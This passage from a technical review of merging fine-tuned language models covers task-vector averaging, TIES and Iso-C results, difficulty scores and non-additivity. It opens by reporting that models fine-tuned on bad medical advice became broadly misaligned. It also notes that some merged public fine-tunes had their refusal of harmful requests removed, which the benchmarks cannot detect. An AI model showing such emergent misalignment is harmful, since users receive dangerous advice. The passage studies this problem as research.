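If this pattern holds for other specialists, stopping fine-tuning early would leave less of the defect for a merge to dilute. But a checkpoint that passes one test may still be fragile. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

Early stopping also failed for models trained on bad medical advice. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 such models, and all of them became misaligned on the main test, on average less than 40% of the way through the task. None could be stopped early enough to avoid this and still keep 90% of what the training taught. Zhou and Rodolà used medical adapters in their merging experiments, so stopping the training of those adapters earlier might not have prevented the broad misalignment while keeping the bad advice.

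## Many public fine-tunes: which merges fail and what the tests miss

Most of the merges described so far combined models that researchers had trained or chosen for the purpose. Public sites offer thousands of fine-tunes whose makers never planned to combine them, and a developer might hope for a better general model by averaging a few. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested this with four base models: Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion.

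### Averages of two to twelve downloads

The researchers downloaded 12 fine-tunes of each base model. Those of the smaller Llama included models for mathematics, coding, safety, smart-home assistance and judging offers on the television programme Shark Tank. The researchers merged random groups of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 fine-tunes, with 15 groups of each size, and then merged all 12. They scored each merge by its mean over 16 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning.

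Their version of task arithmetic used the mean of the task vectors with a scaling factor of 1, which gives the plain average. They also tried two methods that split the merged update into components, as TSV-Merge does with each model's update. Iso-C gives all the components the same strength, and subspace boosting strengthens only the weak ones. The table gives the percentage of merges that beat the base model, then the mean change from the base's score in percentage points, averaged over the four base models.

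| Method | Pairs | Groups of six | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 49%, −0.02 | 100%, +0.74 | 100%, +1.02 |
| Plain average with subspace boosting | 23%, −4.52 | 63%, −0.37 | 100%, +1.07 |
| TIES | 78%, +0.11 | 87%, +0.18 | 75%, +0.13 |
| TIES with subspace boosting | 72%, +0.06 | 97%, +0.31 | 100%, +0.36 |
| Model Stock | 53%, +0.02 | 82%, +0.09 | 100%, +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | 22%, −1.41 | 8%, −2.04 | 0%, −2.36 |
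| Iso-C | 33%, −0.47 | 12%, −1.97 | 0%, −5.36 |

Only a quarter of the individual fine-tunes beat their base, and the fine-tunes as a group averaged 1.1 points below it. Yet every plain average of six or more models beat the base, though only by about a point. No other method improved as reliably with more models. TIES and Model Stock mostly stayed close to the base.

A simple model reproduces the plain average's results. Suppose each update brings a benefit b in proportion to its size and does damage c that grows with the square of its size. If the updates are unrelated, as the nearly perpendicular task vectors here suggest, then averaging K models gives

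change from the base = b − c/K

The changes for single models (−1.11) and for all twelve (+1.02) imply that b is 1.21 and c is 2.32. The formula then predicts changes of 0.05, 0.63, 0.83, 0.92 and 0.98 for groups of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Hitit and colleagues measured −0.02, 0.50, 0.74, 0.87 and 0.93. Other formulas might fit as well, but we would expect this pattern if averaging cancels damage that differs between fine-tunes.

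The fine-tunes need not all improve the same benchmark. If each of twelve models improves a different one, their average has a twelfth of each improvement, and its mean score over all the benchmarks is the same as a single model's. But someone who needs one particular improvement loses most of it. This may explain why adding models helped here but lowered accuracy for Yadav and colleagues, who tested on each specialist's own task.

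Hitit and colleagues also report that, for three of the four base models, averages of four or more fine-tunes usually beat the best single fine-tune. The scores they list for the best fine-tunes make this doubtful. For the smaller Qwen3, the listed score is lower than the base model's, and the same table shows 75% of the individual fine-tunes beating it, which is impossible if that score is the best. For the larger Llama, the listed score is two points above the base model's, and no average of four or more fine-tunes reached it.

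### Long updates again

The methods that did worst also changed the weights most. The plain average, TIES and Model Stock generally stayed within a distance of 50 from the base, while TSV-Merge and Iso-C often moved 100 to 300 away, and farther in the 8-billion-parameter models. Hitit and colleagues suggest that these larger updates moved the merged models out of the base's low-loss region.

Scaling probably accounts for much of the difference. The plain average divides by the number of models, but the published formulas for TSV-Merge and Iso-C start from sums. Iso-C gives all the components their mean strength, which cannot lengthen an update, so its long updates most likely come from the missing division. When Hitit and colleagues left out the division in task arithmetic, accuracy fell quickly as they raised the coefficient. They report no tests of smaller coefficients for TSV-Merge or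 Iso-C, which might have done better with shorter updates.

TIES needed a merge coefficient of only 0.1, and its accuracy fell steadily as the coefficient rose. Hitit and colleagues hypothesize that averaging twelve unrelated updates cancels most of their length, but that TIES discards the small and opposing changes that would cancel the others.

In a smaller experiment, Hitit and colleagues merged three mathematics and three medical fine-tunes of each Qwen3 model. On the larger model, merging all six gave nearly the same scores in each field as merging only that field's three. They conclude that clearly separate fields interfere very little. But the experiment compares merges only with other merges, so it doesn't show how much of each fine-tune's skill survived merging.

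The benchmarks are also of little use for detecting defects. Each set of twelve included at least one fine-tune whose makers had removed its tendency to refuse harmful requests, and the smaller Llama's set also included one trained for safety. None of the 16 benchmarks measures refusals, so a merge could score a point higher overall and be either more or less safe.

### Which task fails

Cao and colleagues compared their merges of eight text-classification specialists against a harder baseline, each specialist's accuracy on its own task. Depending on the base model, the plain average lost a mean of 14% to 29% of that accuracy across the eight tasks. The losses were very uneven, as the results for Qwen2.5-3B show. The last column is a difficulty score that they compute from the models' activations. Higher scores predict a worse merge.

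| Task | Specialist | Plain average | TIES | Difficulty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 82.7 | 81.0 | 79.2 | 1.56 |
| Implication, three answers (MNLI) | 88.4 | 86.2 | 87.8 | 1.47 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 89.5 | 75.5 | 83.6 | 1.78 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 92.6 | 85.0 | 67.8 | 1.68 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 84.2 | 62.6 | 63.2 | 2.51 |
| Implication, two answers (RTE) | 90.3 | 85.2 | 87.7 | 1.73 |
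| Sentiment (SST-2) | 95.4 | 93.7 | 91.9 | 1.72 |
| Pronouns (WNLI) | 73.2 | 38.0 | 46.5 | 4.89 |

The damage on duplicate questions may be worse than it looks. With the 7-billion-parameter model, all five methods scored exactly 63.2% on this task. The most likely explanation is that these merges gave the same answer to every question, and that answer was correct 63.2% of the time.

WNLI had the largest loss, but the test probably had only 71 questions, each worth 1.4 points, because all the published WNLI scores for the Qwen models are multiples of 1/71. On that count, the plain average and TIES differ in the table by six questions, which is too few to rank the methods. But the fall from the specialist's 52 correct answers to 27 is too large to attribute to chance.

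On the 14-billion-parameter model, the specialist got 60 of the 71 right and the plain average got 9. Guessing would get about 35 right, so losing the ability to do the task would not alone explain the merged model's score. If its wrong answers were all the opposite label, swapping the labels would give 62 correct answers, two more than the specialist got. The merge may have kept the distinction but reversed the labels, which could happen if other tasks in the merge use the same labels with opposite meanings. Cao and colleagues count this as a collapse, but a developer who inspected the answers might find it easy to repair.

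They argue that the choice of tasks matters much more than the choice of method, because loss differed significantly between tasks (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶) but not between methods (p = 0.58). But their test did not first remove the large differences between tasks, so comparing methods task by task would be more likely to detect differences between them. DARE's much larger losses on several base models show that the method can matter.

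Cao and colleagues also drew 64 adapters for Mistral 7B at random from a public collection and formed 25 groups of eight. Only one group stayed within 10% of its specialists, and in about two thirds of the groups the worst task lost more than 30%. Judging a group by its worst task is demanding, because if each task independently had a 13% chance of losing that much, 67% of groups of eight would contain at least one such task. The groups also shared adapters, so one that merges badly could cause large losses in several groups.

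### Weight conflicts and hidden states

Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of the eight Qwen2.5-3B specialists and tested whether four measures of conflict between the weights predict these losses. The measures included the share of weights with opposite signs and the cosine between the task vectors. None had a statistically significant correlation with the loss under any merging method.

A measure based on hidden states, the activations inside the network, did better. They ran every specialist on the same 40 inputs, five from each task, and measured the distance d between each pair's activations in the last layer. They then scaled the distances within the group:

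similarity = (largest distance − d) / (largest distance − smallest distance)

A task's difficulty score is 1 divided by its mean similarity to the other tasks. This score correlated significantly with the loss for every method except DARE.

For the eight-task merge in the table, much of the correlation comes from WNLI and duplicate questions. The difficulty score also identified the worst task in three groups of Mistral adapters, but it was less reliable for the other tasks. In one group, a task that lost at least 40% under every method had a lower score than a task that the plain average improved.

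The score did help in choosing what to merge. In one Mistral group, one task lost 71% of its specialist's performance under TIES. Cao and colleagues twice replaced it with a task that had a lower difficulty score, and the worst loss in the group fell to 18% in one case and 19% in the other. But the scaling depends on the group, so developers can't apply one fixed threshold to every merge.

### A bound that is not a floor

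Cao and colleagues support the hidden-state measure with a theorem. Let Δ² be the largest mean squared distance between two specialists' hidden states, and let d now be the number of activations in the layer. The introduction to their paper claims that no weighted average can bring its largest squared distance from any specialist below

Δ² × d / (2(d + 1))

For a layer with thousands of activations, this is close to Δ²/2. A case with two specialists disproves the claim. If one has a hidden state of 0 and the other has a hidden state of Δ, the squared distance from their midpoint to each is Δ²/4.

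The paper's later statement of the theorem has the bounds the right way round. Every merge is at least Δ²/4 from some specialist, and some weighted average is no farther from any specialist than the larger expression. This larger bound is for the worst arrangement, with all specialists equally far apart. The centre of three such models is Δ²/3 from each, and the centre of eight is 7Δ²/16.

The proof also assumes that averaging weights averages the hidden states, but low loss along the line between two models does not guarantee this. It further assumes that every weighted average of the specialists has an equally low training loss, which rules out much of the damage the theorem is meant to explain. So the experiments are better evidence for the hidden-state measure than the theorem is.

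### Why one weight measure worked and others failed

Lee and colleagues predicted most of their collapses from the weights alone, using measures that grow with the size of the updates. Proportions such as sign conflict, which would stay the same if both updates were doubled, failed for them. All four weight measures that failed in Cao and colleagues' test are also proportions. Cao and colleagues did not test measures that grow with update size, so the two papers' results seem compatible.

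Update size also varied far more in Lee and colleagues' merges than in Cao and colleagues'. Lee and colleagues merged models ranging from light fine-tunes to those with long further pretraining, and their highest warning score was more than a thousand times the lowest. Cao and colleagues' 28 pairs came from eight fine-tunes of one base on short classification tasks. They do not report update sizes, but these probably differed much less, so size would explain little of the variation in their results.

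The two studies also use different baselines. Lee and colleagues compare a merge with the base model, while Cao and colleagues compare it with the specialists. A merge that barely changes the base model would therefore count as harmless in the first study, but as a failure in the second if it had lost most of what the specialists learned.

Update size is therefore a reasonable predictor of whether a merge will damage the base model's existing abilities. Distance between hidden states may help show which specialist's skill is at risk. None of the experiments so far has tested both measures on the same merges, so it isn't clear how much better they would predict damage together than either would alone.

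### When two updates do more than add up

A merged model can also seem sound on some prompts and not on others. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured how far the combined effect of two updates differs from the sum of their separate effects. They used the scores, called logits, that a model gives to every possible next token:

1. Run a prompt through the base, the base plus update A, the base plus update B, and the base plus both.
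2. Predict the merged model's logits as (A's logits) + (B's logits) − (the base's logits).
3. Convert the predicted and actual logits into probabilities, and measure the distance between them.
4. Divide by the distance between the merged model's probabilities and the base's.

Zhu and colleagues average the distances from step 3 and step 4 separately, over 60 prompts and 36 combinations of coefficients from 0.2 to 1.2, and then divide one average by the other. Each coefficient multiplies one task vector, so setting both to 1 adds both updates in full.

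Suppose the base model scores a token 1 point below its only rival, update A raises the token's score by 2 points, and update B raises it by 3. The token's predicted lead is then 4 points. If the merged model has that lead, its non-additivity is zero, whether or not the token is the right answer.

Zhu and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics, code, instructions and safety, then rescaled the task vectors to equal lengths. The table gives the non-additivity of two merges as a percentage.

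| Prompts | Code + mathematics | Code + safety | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| Instructions | 1.7 | 9.3 | 7.6 |
| Safety | 4.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Mathematics | 2.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The difference on code prompts also appeared in two other sizes of Qwen2.5, in a fully fine-tuned model and in Llama 3.1 8B, where it was between 4 and 10 points.

On mathematics prompts, the two merges had almost equal ratios partly because step 4 divides the interaction by how far the merge moved from the base. The code and safety merge had 2.4 times as much interaction on these prompts as the code and mathematics merge, but it had also moved 2.3 times as far. On code prompts, it had 4.7 times as much interaction but had moved only 1.4 times as far. Zhu and colleagues do not establish why the code and safety updates interact so strongly on code prompts.

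High non-additivity can occur without conflict. In a separate comparison on code prompts, the highest value, 9.3%, came from merging two code models that differed only in their random seed. Adding a random update of the same length gave less than 1%. The two code updates produce the same skill, but adding both in full is like applying one at double strength, and doubling an update may not double its effect.

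Before training adapters for summarisation and translation, Zhu and colleagues predicted which of their pairings would be more non-additive. All eight comparisons matched the predictions when averaged over six kinds of prompt, but only three did on mathematics prompts alone. The averaged result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because only 12 distinct assignments of the tasks were possible, so even a perfect score has a p-value of 0.083.

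### The same prompts in another format

Zhu and colleagues next presented 60 public coding problems in three formats: plain text, the instruction template used to train the adapters, and Qwen's own chat template, which the adapters had not been trained on. The difference in non-additivity between the code-safety merge and the code-mathematics merge was as follows.

| Format | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
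|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 6.9 | 3.7 to 10.9 |
| Training template | 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.9 |
| Untrained chat template | 12.5 | 7.7 to 20.9 |

They had predicted that the difference would disappear in the chat template too, but it grew. They conclude that tests in the training format can miss interference that appears with plain prompts.

Zhu, the first author, examined the cause in a companion study, *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026). Using the training template made the merged model's output about 13 times as distant from the base's, while the interaction stayed about the same size or grew. The ratio of interaction to distance became much smaller because the template strengthened the intended effects of fine-tuning, not because it removed the interaction.

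The template did not always keep the ratio low. Zhu found that the ratio in the training format rose from 0.003 with two task vectors to 0.82 with six. A merge of many models can therefore be highly non-additive even in the format those models were trained on.

Zhu and colleagues ran the code generated by the two merges and compared the share of programming problems solved at the first attempt. The difference in non-additivity was 4.1 points on one test (interval −2.4 to 12.6) and −0.1 points on another. These results are compatible with both no difference and a moderate one, so they don't show whether the interaction on plain prompts makes the code worse.

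### Removing the interaction does not repair the merge

The companion study tested directly whether this interaction causes merges to collapse. At each layer, it can be calculated from the same four models:

interaction = merged activation − A's activation − B's activation + base activation

If the four activations are 7, 3, 4 and 1 in that order, the interaction is 1. Subtracting it lowers the merged activation from 7 to 6, which is what it would be if the two separate effects were just added together.

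In two-model merges, removing the interaction at a late layer made the output more additive. For code and safety, it eliminated 56% of the measured non-additivity. Removing it at an early layer had almost no effect, because the later layers rebuilt it to about 99% of its original size.

Zhu then looked for a merge that had failed, and found one by adding six task vectors with a coefficient of 1.5. The coefficient multiplies the sum, so this update is nine times as long as the one from plain averaging. In three training runs, the coding score fell from about 0.9 to 0.40, 0.19 and 0.67. Removing the interaction did not repair the merge at any layer tested, and at the last layer it left each run's score unchanged. The merged model still failed even when Zhu removed the interaction continuously and at every position in the text.

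Adding the interaction a second time did damage, in one case reducing the coding score from 0.40 to zero, so the scores were sensitive enough to show changes of this size. In a collapsed merge of three 7-billion-parameter adapters, with a coefficient of 2 on their sum, removing the interaction recovered at most 4% of the lost performance.

These results suggest that the separate effects of such large updates are harmful even when they simply add up. They do not show that the other tasks' updates are harmless. If five unrelated updates each shift an activation slightly in the wrong direction, the shifts can add up exactly and still ruin the answer. Combining the updates causes this loss, so it is interference in the ordinary sense, but it contributes nothing to the interaction term. The calculation of dilution and accumulated disturbance therefore still applies, and Zhu's results fit Lee and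 colleagues' finding that large updates are dangerous even when they hardly conflict.

The experiments used such large coefficients that they are weaker evidence about plain averages, which may fail for other reasons. The main collapse also involved only one small model. Zhu urges similar caution about the larger model, where only one of three training runs met his preset criterion for collapse.

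### What to measure after merging

Non-additivity was also a poor guide to which merging method worked best. The table compares four methods on the collapsed six-task merge. "Trimming only" uses only the first step of TIES. The last column is the mean distance between the merged model's hidden states and the specialists'.

| Method | Coding score | Non-additivity | Distance from specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
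| TIES | 0.84 | 0.93 | 26.7 |
| Trimming only | 0.73 | 0.77 | 31.2 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.42 | 0.64 | 38.1 |
| DARE | 0.18 | 0.68 | 44.7 |

TIES had the best coding score and the highest non-additivity, so a developer who chose the most additive merge would have rejected it. This is partly because Zhu calculated each method's expected result from that method's own version of the updates. When he used the same expected result for all four methods, their non-additivity was almost identical, but their coding scores differed widely.

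Distance from the specialists ranked all four methods correctly. It also ranked them correctly in the collapsed 7-billion-parameter merge, where TIES solved 67% of school mathematics problems and DARE solved 31%. Cao and colleagues' measure also uses hidden states, but it compares the specialists before merging, so it can help choose which models to combine. Zhu's measure compares each finished merge with its specialists, so it can help choose between methods. However, four methods and a few collapsed merges are not much evidence for a general rule.

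This measure can mislead when one of the constituent models has a defect, because it gives a better score to a merge whose internal behavior is closer to that of its specialists. If one specialist gives bad medical advice, a short distance on medical prompts may mean that the merged model has kept the bad advice. A developer who wants to remove a defect would have to compare the merge with a model that lacks it, and then read the answers.

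The prompt format also matters for such tests. Zhu and colleagues recommend testing merges on plain prompts like those users will send, as well as in the training template. Hitit and colleagues used no chat templates in their benchmarks, so their gains may not carry over to a chatbot that always uses one. A developer could test the same questions in the plain format, each constituent model's training format and the format planned for release. This is only a precaution when testing for defects, because neither of the two Zhu studies measured harmful answers or refusals.

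A test must also be able to detect the skill that the merge is supposed to keep. On Zhu's coding test for the small model, the base scored 0.96 and the coding specialist 0.92, so the test could reveal a collapse, but a merge that had lost everything the specialist learned could still have passed. Running the base and every specialist before testing any merge would expose this problem.
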